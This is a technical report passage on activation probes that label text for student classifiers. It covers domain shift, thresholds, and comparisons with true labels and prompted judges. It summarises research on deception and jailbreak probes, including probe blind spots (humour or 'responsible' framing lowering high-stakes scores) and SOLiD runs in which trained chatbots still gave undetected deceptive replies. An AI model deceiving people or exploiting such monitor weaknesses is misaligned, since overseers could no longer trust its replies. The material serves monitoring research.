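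Particular words and styles can produce an offset too. Using hand-written prompts, McKenzie and colleagues found other weaknesses in the high-stakes probe that reacted to the word "emergency". Humour could lower the score of a serious request, and so could ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". The score also fell when a request for ways to harass people in the street came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. These individual examples don't establish error rates, but hospital notes use "emergency" routinely and forum threads are full of jokes, so in a mixed corpus this probe would probably give the notes too many positive labels and the threads too few.

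### Rankings that transfer and thresholds that don't

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction for compliance in a small model's activations, along with a threshold, in each of 20 domains and tested both on every other domain. Ranking transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and none of the 380 ordered pairs fell below 0.79. The thresholds transferred much less well. A threshold set for a false positive rate of 5% in one domain had a median rate of 7% elsewhere, but in the worst 5% of cases the rate was at least 26%. The expected calibration error rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains, and soft labels with that error would be wrong by about 16 percentage points on average.

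Text in curated datasets can be a different domain from what users type. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers set a threshold on 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, so that 5% would score above it. The rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but prompts from real users tended to score higher, so more of them exceeded the threshold. A threshold set on 200 real-user prompts produced fewer false positives, so the small sample wasn't the cause. Developers who set a threshold on ordinary chat, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for their deception probe, should therefore take the chat from the same traffic as the corpus.

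Toxic prompts' scores can also vary between datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process. The paper then tested the probes on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sounded harmful, all from another benchmark, OR-Bench. As a text-only baseline, it trained logistic regression on short sequences of characters from the same XSTest prompts.

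| Classifier | AUROC, unseen XSTest prompt types | AUROC, OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

The last column uses the default probability threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so only about 41% to 58% of their positive labels on OR-Bench would have been correct. A student trained on these labels would learn to flag requests that merely sound dangerous.

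Tsatsos also chose the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, this threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model. The default threshold caught far more of them, so the XSTest threshold must have been stricter. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because a probe with thousands of weights can push its 450 training prompts well away from the boundary. A threshold set on those prompts will then be too strict for new text from any domain. Developers should set thresholds on texts that the probe has not trained on.

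### When the ranking fails as well

New thresholds can't help if the probe ranks a domain's texts in the wrong order. In the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the training instructions mattered far more than the subject of the training facts. Subject may therefore be a poor way to divide a corpus into domains, and the kind of deception seems to matter more.

With the standard honest and deceptive instructions, Natarajan and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It reached 0.984 on lies the model was explicitly instructed to tell, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a part of the MASK benchmark in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on that part to 0.697. When the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset, the average over all ten rose to 0.797,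 but this figure is optimistic because they picked the instructions after seeing the test results. The best single set of instructions, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721.

In one of the failures, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In a corpus of public-relations replies, such a probe could label the most candid answers as lies.

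Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain the information a probe needed. Some of that performance may come from quirks of each dataset, because a random split leaves the same quirks in both parts. Still, the result suggests that a few labels from the target domain can improve a probe considerably. McKenzie and colleagues raised their high-stakes probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the target data, and to more than 0.97 by adding 256.

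### When the activations no longer separate the classes

Labels from the new domain help only if the subject model's activations there still distinguish positives from negatives. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with true and false statements, which they altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on more of the same kind. A low AUROC therefore means the probe could not separate true statements from false ones using the activations, even with suitable training data.

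On simple factual statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher, which fell as the statements' average perplexity rose. Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. With a non-linear probe, the slope for the same model was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as on the simple statements. The slope was nearly flat for Gemma-3-4B and steepest for Llama-3.1-70B, so using a larger subject model does not reliably prevent this decline. Translation, however, reduced the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so a developer can't rely on perplexity alone to find the texts on which a probe will fail.

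Some of these alterations are artificial, and the study concerns factual truth, which may be more fragile than harmfulness or high stakes. But typos and other languages are common in real corpora. If a probe trained on hand-labelled texts from such a domain still does poorly, the developer should try another layer or subject model, or get the labels another way.

### A lie detector in a labelling pipeline

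*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., FAR.AI, 2026) studied domain shift in SOLiD, a method in which probe scores affect the training of a model that reads text. A linear probe on a chatbot's middle layer flags replies that may be deceptive. An expensive, reliable labeller scores the flagged replies, and a cheap labeller that plausible lies can fool scores the rest. These scores determine which reply in each pair counts as preferred. A reward model, which is a language model with a head that outputs one number, learns the preferences from text, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

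The researchers simulated both labellers on DolusChat, a dataset that pairs truthful replies with deceptive ones. The simulated labellers preferred an unflagged lie to the truthful reply 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only 12% of the time. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, 34% of the final chatbot's replies were deceptive and undetected for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one.

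In those runs, the probe's training data also came from DolusChat. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained probes on two other datasets, MASK and a small set of true and false facts, and applied them to DolusChat. The table shows the share of honest replies that each probe flagged at a threshold that caught 90% of the lies. The last column applies the precision formula to a corpus in which 2% of replies are deceptive.

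| Subject model | Probe's training data | Honest replies flagged | Correct share of positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 86% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 33% |
| Llama | True and false facts | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 49% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 3–4% |

A false positive in SOLiD mainly wastes the expensive labeller's time, but when the probe alone labels the corpus, a false positive becomes a wrong training label.

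The probe's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on replies from other, stronger models and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own replies. At strict detection targets, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones, even though the prompts came from the same dataset in both cases. A developer who trains a probe on one model's text and uses it to label another's should treat the change of model as a change of domain.

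The variant SOLiD-Defer drops the expensive labeller and penalises every flagged reply, so false flags enter the training labels. Surprisingly, this did not increase undetected deception, even with a MASK probe that flagged about half of the honest replies, probably because replies are compared in pairs. If the probe flags both replies, each is equally likely to be preferred. If it flags only the lie, the truthful reply is preferred 88% of the time. With false flags on half of the truthful replies, the truthful reply is therefore still preferred in about 69% of the pairs in which the probe catches the lie. Labels for single texts lack this protection, because each false flag directly trains the student to treat an honest reply as deceptive.

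### A change of subject model

Replacing the subject model changes the activations even if the texts stay the same. The effect of the replacement depends on whether the new model descends from the old one. Tsatsos applied each base model's probes, without retraining, to the developer's chat version of that model and to a reasoning model made by training the base on text from DeepSeek-R1. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

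If rotation were the only change and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, which is 87% for a rotation of 30°. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights, so rotation in other directions doesn't affect the score.

The thresholds were less stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A developer may therefore be able to keep a probe when moving to a successor of the same base model, but should set its threshold again.

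Between unrelated models, a probe's weights are useless, because the same position in an activation means different things in each. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed no better than chance, although the two models' activations have the same size. Their solution describes each text by its relation to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

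1. Choose 300 to 600 anchor texts and run each model over them.
2. For each text, join the activations from all layers of a model into one long vector $g(x)$.
3. Replace that vector with its angles to the anchors' vectors, $r_i(x) = \arccos\dfrac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$, where $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor.
4. Train a linear probe on these angles in one model, then apply it to the angles from another.

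A text about explosives should be close to the anchors about weapons in both models, even if the models' activations have nothing else in common. The new model has to process the anchors only once, and it needs no labels.

In each of three groups of tasks, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model. For unsafe replies to prompts from Toxic-chat, for example, the AUROC was 0.836 for transferred probes and 0.875 for the new model's own. Recall at a 10% false positive rate fell more. Some transfers failed altogether. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on that model. Transfer was also harder when both the model and the data changed. A probe trained on BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, scored only 0.651 on Toxic-chat's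 real conversations in a new model, and many of those conversations were far from any anchor.

This method can replace a text student when the aim is to use a probe on another model whose activations are available. People who have a judge but no access to activations still need the student.

### Checks for domain dependence

**Leave one domain out.** The developer trains the probe on every domain except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each domain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers of malicious prompts, treating each dataset as a domain:

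$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on all the datasets except $D_i$. The results can differ greatly from ordinary cross-validation. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), probes for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.998 when the test prompts came from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, the best average was 0.918. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation and 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, so the average says little about any one domain. Only seven of the datasets contained both malicious and benign prompts, which a meaningful AUROC requires.

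Testing a probe on a new domain doesn't show whether it relies on something all the domains share. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about others, but all the lies used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Kramár and colleagues made their test harder by changing more than the subject. They took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. They also used benign prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for the final test.

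A developer who trains a student can hold out a domain in two ways. Leaving the domain out of the seed set but keeping it in the corpus tests how well the student learns from the probe's labels in a domain that is new to the probe. Leaving it out of both also tests the student's own transfer to a new domain, which can be weak for fine-tuned classifiers. Neither test covers domains the developer has not thought to collect.

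**Results should be reported separately for each domain.** A pooled AUROC can be misleadingly low, as in the example with chats and code, or misleadingly high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chats and 900 of 1,000 code transcripts are positive. A probe that gives every chat 0.2 and every code transcript 0.8 can't tell positives from negatives within either domain, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.95. Separate AUROCs would reveal this, but they wouldn't reveal an offset between the domains' scores, since chats and code each have an AUROC of 1.0 in the earlier example. The report for each domain should therefore also include recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use. Estimates from small domains will still be imprecise. If the probe catches 8 of 10 positives, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

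**Thresholds should be set separately for each domain.** Benign texts from each domain are enough to control the false positive rate. With 200 per domain and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%. Recall may still be poor in a domain where positives score barely above negatives, and only labelled positives can reveal this. Flagging the same percentage of texts in every domain requires no labels, but it ignores real differences in how common the property is. Soft labels need a separate calibration for each domain instead of a threshold. All of this assumes that the developer can assign each text to a domain, which is difficult for mixed texts such as a support chat containing 50 lines of code.

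A developer should compare the probe with a text-only baseline that uses the same training and test texts, including test texts from a domain absent from training. Tsatsos's probes beat his baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench. A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. Among the baselines he tried on XSTest, a classifier that counted single words scored 0.679, while one that used sequences of characters scored 0.728. Even a large margin doesn't prove that the probe measures the intended property, because a probe that measures tone or apparent danger could also beat a baseline that relies on vocabulary. A developer can also train the same kind of classifier to predict the probe's labels from the name of the domain alone. If it does much better than the true shares of positives would allow, the labels contain an offset between domains.

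**The student should be tested on labels the probe did not make.** People should label texts from every domain without seeing the probe's scores, and the developer should compare both the probe and the student with those labels. If both make the same mistakes in one domain, the probe's labels for that domain need correcting. If only the student makes them, the cause is more likely to be its training or text missing from its input. Independent labels can still share the probe's errors. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so Tsatsos limits his conclusions to those labels. A language model or a hurried person may also react to the word "emergency", so it is worth having someone who knows the subject read a few texts from the domains where the probe and the labels agree most closely.

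## Probe labels compared with the subject model's own answers

Anyone who can run a probe on the subject model can also ask that model for the label. If its own answers make equally good labels, the probe is unnecessary. Brown and Russell compared the two on multiple-choice questions, where the model's answer is easy to read from the probability it gives each option. They trained the same student either on those probabilities or on a probe's output, and called the probe version Probe-KD (for knowledge distillation).

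They argue that a model's activations often contain the right answer but its output distorts it. The model has to express its choice as one token among many, most of which aren't valid answers, and the wording of the prompt can change the result. Asadian and Salehi-Abari (2021) had already used intermediate layers for teaching in *Distilling Knowledge via Intermediate Classifiers*, where they attached classifiers to a teacher's layers at various depths. They were addressing the capacity gap, which is the problem that distillation works less well when the teacher is much larger than the student.

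### The method and its loss

The subject model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Brown and Russell used four benchmarks: AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems with five options), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions with four options), and MMLU. Each training set had about 1,100 to 2,300 questions.

They fitted a probe to the correct answers, using the last token's activation at every layer. One version of the probe was linear, and another was a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 86 million parameters that encodes text but doesn't generate it, with a classification head on top. Its loss was

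$$L = \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{probe}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(y, \text{student})$$

with $\alpha = 0.7$. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the true answer $y$. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose the probe gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A student that gives each option 0.25 has a divergence of 0.30, and one that gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 has a divergence of 0.90. The order of the two distributions matters because only one of them weights the terms. Here it is the probe's, so the student is penalised most for giving little probability to an option the probe favours. If the first option is correct, the first student also has a cross-entropy of 1.39, and its total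 loss is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1.39, or about 0.62.

The KL term softens both distributions with a temperature of $\tau = 2$, which affects the balance between the two terms in the loss. Hinton and colleagues, who also mixed soft labels with true ones, noted that the gradient from the soft labels shrinks by a factor of about $\tau^2$, so they multiplied that term by $\tau^2$. *REDistill* (2026) derives the same correction for another family of divergences. Brown and Russell's published loss has no such factor. If their code follows the formula, the effective weights are roughly 0.18 for the probe and 0.30 for the true answers, so the true answers influenced the student more than the probe did. The approximation is loose at a temperature as low as 2, but it suggests that the experiment understates any difference between labellers.

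A bigger difference from the procedure in this report is that every training question already had a true answer. The published algorithm fits the probe on a set of questions and then computes soft labels for those same questions. The linear probe has 100,352 weights per option, enough to fit 2,000 questions perfectly, so its labels may mostly repeat the true answers with less certainty. Its accuracy on test questions is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the labels the student received. Labelling each question with a probe fitted on other questions, as in cross-validation, would avoid this problem.

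### Accuracy of the labellers

On test questions, the probes were at least as accurate as the model's own answers in every case except the linear probe on MMLU:

| Benchmark | Model's own answers | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 44.7% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.7% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| MMLU | 71.4% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from up to 2,000 correct answers on AQuA-RAT, while the model had five examples in its prompt. A fairer test gives the same labels to a classifier that uses only the model's outputs. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu et al., 2025) reports such a test on Llama3 70B, with 14,621 AQuA-RAT test questions. The model's direct answers were 36.5% accurate. Logistic regression reached 36.9% using the model's raw scores for the options and 44.1% using the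 last layer's activation. A small neural network using every layer reached 47.2%. Training on the labels barely improved accuracy when the classifier had only the raw scores, so on these algebra problems the activations held information that the outputs lacked.

This advantage was much smaller on some other subjects. On MMLU, the network scored 74.1%, the model's direct answers 73.9%, and logistic regression on the last layer 65.9%. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. Chételat and colleagues found the largest gains on benchmarks where the model was least confident in its answers. Fine-tuning the model itself beat the network on all six of their datasets but took far more compute.

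Near-duplicate questions may exaggerate the gap on AQuA-RAT. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found that about 2% of the dataset's training questions are near-duplicates of about 30% of its test questions. If Brown and Russell drew their 2,000 training questions at random, about 40 would be near-duplicates of test questions, which a probe could learn from but the prompted model could not. Chételat and colleagues took their test set from the training questions, so near-duplicates may also appear in both their training and test sets.

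Algebra also takes several steps, which the model can't write down when its answer is read from option probabilities. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that written reasoning helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Qwen 2 7B's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 53.5% in the category of tasks where it gained most. Some of what a probe seems to extract from activations might therefore appear in the model's answers if the model could reason first. Labels from reasoned answers would take more computation to produce, but they are a more demanding comparison than single-token probabilities.

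### Accuracy of the students

The averages in the last column give each benchmark equal weight.

| What the student learned from | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels alone | 29.3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| True labels with label smoothing | 27.6 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 33.8 | 46.7 |
| Two-layer probe | 29.4 | 50.1 | 75.1 | 30.7 | 46.3 |
| Linear probe | 29.3 | 51.5 | 74.3 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
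| Probe fitted by Contrast-Consistent Search | 28.5 | 49.7 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Model's answer probabilities | 26.6 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 24.5 | 44.1 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23.8 |

Students trained on probe labels scored higher than students trained on the model's answer probabilities, by an average of 2.2 points for the two-layer probe and about 1.5 for the linear probe. Most of the two-layer probe's lead comes from MMLU, where the student trained on answer probabilities scored slightly below random guessing, even though the model itself was right 71.4% of the time. The MMLU result is therefore weak evidence that probe labels are better. On ARC-Challenge, the student trained on answer probabilities scored 0.8 points higher than the two-layer probe's student.

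Brown and Russell's results contradict their claim that Probe-KD consistently matches or exceeds training on true labels across all four benchmarks. Training on true labels alone scored 2.2 points higher than the two-layer probe on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 higher on MMLU, 1.6 lower on ARC-Easy, and about the same on AQuA-RAT. They also say that label smoothing does substantially worse than Probe-KD, but smoothing has the higher average. Smoothing adds no information from any model, so these averages give no sign that the probe added useful information to the answer key.

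None of the methods near the top of the table is clearly ahead of the others. ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 test questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. Brown and Russell trained five students with different random seeds for the main experiments, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty, because every student is tested on the same questions. The choice of seeds also affects the scores. In a separate comparison of students, which used three seeds, the same DeBERTa model scored 28.7% on AQuA-RAT with probe labels and 27.8% with answer probabilities, a gap of 0.9 points instead of 2.8.

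That comparison also included larger students. On AQuA-RAT, a ModernBERT model with 149 million parameters scored 2.8 points higher when trained on probe labels than on the subject model's own answers, and one with 395 million scored 0.7 points higher. DeBERTa-v3-large scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing with either kind of label. The paper's text claims gains of 4.2 points for the smallest student and 5.6 for the largest, but its table doesn't support those figures.

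These differences are all small compared with the accuracy gap between the probe and its student. On MMLU, the two-layer probe was 73.5% accurate and its student 30.7%, so the student kept only 12% of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with 69% on ARC-Easy. The probe reads activations from a 7-billion-parameter model that has already done the algebra or recalled the facts. A student with 86 million parameters probably can't do either, whatever labels it is trained on. This missing computation, discussed earlier, leaves little room for one set of labels to outperform another.

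Kale's early predictors learned more from a probe's scores than from the outcomes the probe was trained on, probably because the scores contained less chance variation. An accurate answer key for multiple-choice questions has no such noise, because each question's correct option is fixed.

### Calibration, fine-tuning and small training sets

Brown and Russell's calibration result on AQuA-RAT is stronger. They compared each model's accuracy with its mean confidence, the average probability it gave its favourite option:

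| Source | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student trained on answer probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Two-layer probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student trained on the two-layer probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The student trained on the model's own answers inherited the model's overconfidence, while the student trained on the probe's labels was overconfident by only about 6 points. For a developer who wants soft labels, this is a better reason to use a probe than the difference in accuracy. However, the measure is crude, because a student that put 29% on its top option every time would look almost perfectly calibrated. A developer with labelled examples might also close much of the gap without a probe, by fitting a temperature to the model's answer probabilities before using them as labels.

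Training the probe requires true answers, which a developer could instead use to fine-tune the subject model. Brown and Russell tried this with LoRA on AQuA-RAT and raised the model's accuracy from 44.7% to 52.3%, higher than either probe's, but the student trained on the model's answer probabilities improved only from 26.6% to 27.8%. A student trained on a probe of the fine-tuned model scored 28.7%, below the 29.4% from a probe of the original model. Training the two-layer probe on saved activations took under five minutes, while fine-tuning took a few hours.

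A gain of 7.6 points in the subject model therefore changed the student's accuracy by little more than a point. Replacing the subject model also had little effect. Student accuracy was 27.5% with probe labels from TinyLlama-1.1B and 27.8% with labels from Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The reason may be that the probe's labels on its own training questions are mostly a softened version of the answer key, which is the same whichever subject model is used. The student may also be too small to benefit from better labels.

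Brown and Russell expected probe labels to help most when training data are scarce. They varied the number of AQuA-RAT questions used for training:

| Training questions | Answer probabilities | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| 667 | 24.9 | 28.8 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| 1,333 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| 1,667 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 29.4 |

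Both probes led at all six sizes, which is the most consistent evidence in the study that probe labels beat answer probabilities. But the six runs aren't independent tests, because they all use the same benchmark and subject model. The lead also doesn't shrink steadily as data increase, although the paper suggests it does. For the two-layer probe, the lead is 2.4 points with 333 questions and 2.8 with 2,000, and it is widest at 1,667 only because the student trained on answer probabilities did unusually badly there. The comparison covers only distillation methods, so it doesn't show whether 333 true labels would do better with a probe than without one, which is the practical question for someone with a small seed set.

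### Training the student to match hidden states

A student can also learn from activations without a probe, by training its own activations (hidden states) to resemble the subject model's. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) describes this as a complement to the more common distillation of output probabilities. In Brown and Russell's version, a projection converts between the two models' activation sizes, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the activations. This version averaged 41.3%, the worst of their methods, and did especially poorly on ARC-Challenge, at 38.6%. An earlier variant, Patient-KD, averaged 44.9%.

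Matching hidden states worked better in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, a 2026 paper that built its students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of the 36 layers of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Students that matched both hidden states and outputs beat those that matched outputs alone by 2% to 3%, and both beat students trained without a teacher by 4% to 9%. The copied layers gave these students activations of the same size and largely the same meaning as the teacher's from the start, whereas DeBERTa comes from another model family and had to learn how its activations correspond to the teacher's from a few thousand questions.

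A poor choice of layers is a less likely explanation for Brown and Russell's result. Yu, Wen and Mou, in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, found that the choice of layers to pair makes little difference, and that even pairing them in reverse order produces surprisingly good students. Probe labels avoid the compatibility problem because the student only has to match a few probabilities. They are probably the more practical way to pass on what the activations contain when the judge comes from a different model family.

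### From exam questions to detectors of behaviour

Brown and Russell's results modestly support the claim that probe labels are better than a model's single-token answers, and more strongly support the claim that probe labels are less overconfident. The results give no reason to prefer probe labels to true labels where true labels exist. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a detector of deception or sycophancy, because multiple-choice questions differ from such behaviour in several ways.

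The correct option is the same whatever the subject model does, but whether a reply is deceptive depends partly on what the model was doing when it wrote it. Probes can also be trained to predict a model's behavior. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt to predict the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong. These probes beat chance on every dataset. But Probe-KD trained its probes to predict the correct answer, so it doesn't test how well a student can learn a signal about the subject model itself.

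On an exam question, the model has no obvious reason to hide what it has worked out, and its errors come from limited ability or an awkward format. If a developer asks whether an earlier reply was deceptive, the model might lie again, so a probe's advantage over the model's own answer could be much larger than on AQuA-RAT. It could also be smaller if the model readily recognises the behaviour when asked, as it may for ordinary harmful requests. Results on exam questions can't show which is more likely.

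Each benchmark also had its own probe, trained on the same kind of questions as the test. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that detectors built on this information generalise only within a particular skill. A behaviour detector has to work in situations its seed examples didn't include. The behaviour may also appear in only one text in a hundred, so the false positive rate matters, and accuracy on questions with four or five options doesn't measure it.

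The same data would allow a closer test of probe labelling. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which introduced AQuA-RAT, describes a set of 100,000 problems, and Brown and Russell trained on 2,000. A probe trained on those 2,000 could label the other 98,000 or so, after removal of near-duplicates. One student would train on the probe's labels, another on the subject model's answers to the same problems, and a third on the 2,000 true labels, with no true labels mixed into the first two sets. Each student would need to be large enough to do some algebra. At Brown and Russell's figure of about 400 kilobytes per question, storing the activations would take roughly 39 gigabytes, but almost no storage would be needed if the probe scored each question as the model processed it.

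## Probe labels compared with prompted judges and with direct training

A developer with 500 labelled examples and 50,000 unlabelled texts can train a judge without a probe. The developer could fine-tune the judge on the 500 examples alone, or on the 50,000 texts after labelling them with either a strong language model or a classifier fine-tuned on the 500 examples. Probe labels are worth using only if they produce a better judge than these alternatives, or an equally good one for less money.

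A fair comparison uses the same seed labels, unlabelled texts, student and test set for every method. If the probe learns from 500 examples and a prompted judge gets only a written instruction, the probe may win because it had more information about the task. The same examples should therefore go in the judge's prompt or be used to choose between prompts. The test labels should come from people or known facts, because labels from one of the competing methods would favour that method.

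Galatolo and Beloucif meet most of these conditions when they compare probe labels with direct training. Both methods start from the same model, are tested on the same prompts and, in the main test, use the same seed labels. Only the probe method uses the unlabelled pairs, because direct training cannot use them. Their comparison of labellers is narrower. They measured how accurately a probe, a prompted judge and a fine-tuned classifier label preference pairs, but did not train students on the judge's or classifier's labels.

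### How many true labels a probe can replace

In the main test, one copy of a chatbot was trained on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, and another on 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe that had been trained on the same 500. A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared the two copies' replies to 500 prompts. Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the test with a larger number of true labels for the directly trained copy, while the probe still had 500. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which the probe-labelled copy won, then the percentage on which it lost. The rest were ties.

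| Model | 500 true labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

With 500 prompts, a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The probe labels therefore clearly helped two of the five models when both methods used the same number of true labels. When direct training used 1,000 true labels, neither method was clearly better, and when it used 2,500, it did better on every model. On this dataset, 500 true labels and a probe were as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 true labels alone.

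Even that may overstate the probe's advantage. The published settings are one pass over the data, 64 pairs per training step, and a learning rate that rises over the first 100 steps. At those settings, 50,000 pairs give about 780 steps, 5,000 give 78, and 500 give 8. If the small runs also used these settings, every directly trained copy in the table finished training before its learning rate reached the intended level. Several passes over the 500 true labels might have closed the gap, so a fair comparison also needs a training schedule that suits each amount of data.

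Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on between 10 and 1,000 seed pairs, trained chatbots on the probes' labels, and compared each chatbot with the model before preference training. The chatbot won or tied about 77% of the time with 250 seed pairs and 81% with 500, and improved little with more pairs.

### Three labellers on the same pairs

The next table shows the percentage of pairs that each labeller got right. The LoRA classifier had the same 500 labels as the probe.

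| Model and method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA classifier | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 48.7 | 66.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 61.5 | 79.0 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 51.2 | 85.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, probe | 58.2 | 77.7 | 62.6 |
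| Qwen 3 14B, prompted | 47.2 | 89.9 | 71.2 |

When prompted, the smallest model performed no better than chance, while a probe on its activations did much better. Prompt wording doesn't seem to explain the gap. GEPA, which automatically rewrites a prompt based on its results, changed the 0.6B model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On Gemma 3 4B, it added at most 2 points on UltraFeedback and reduced accuracy on Nectar.

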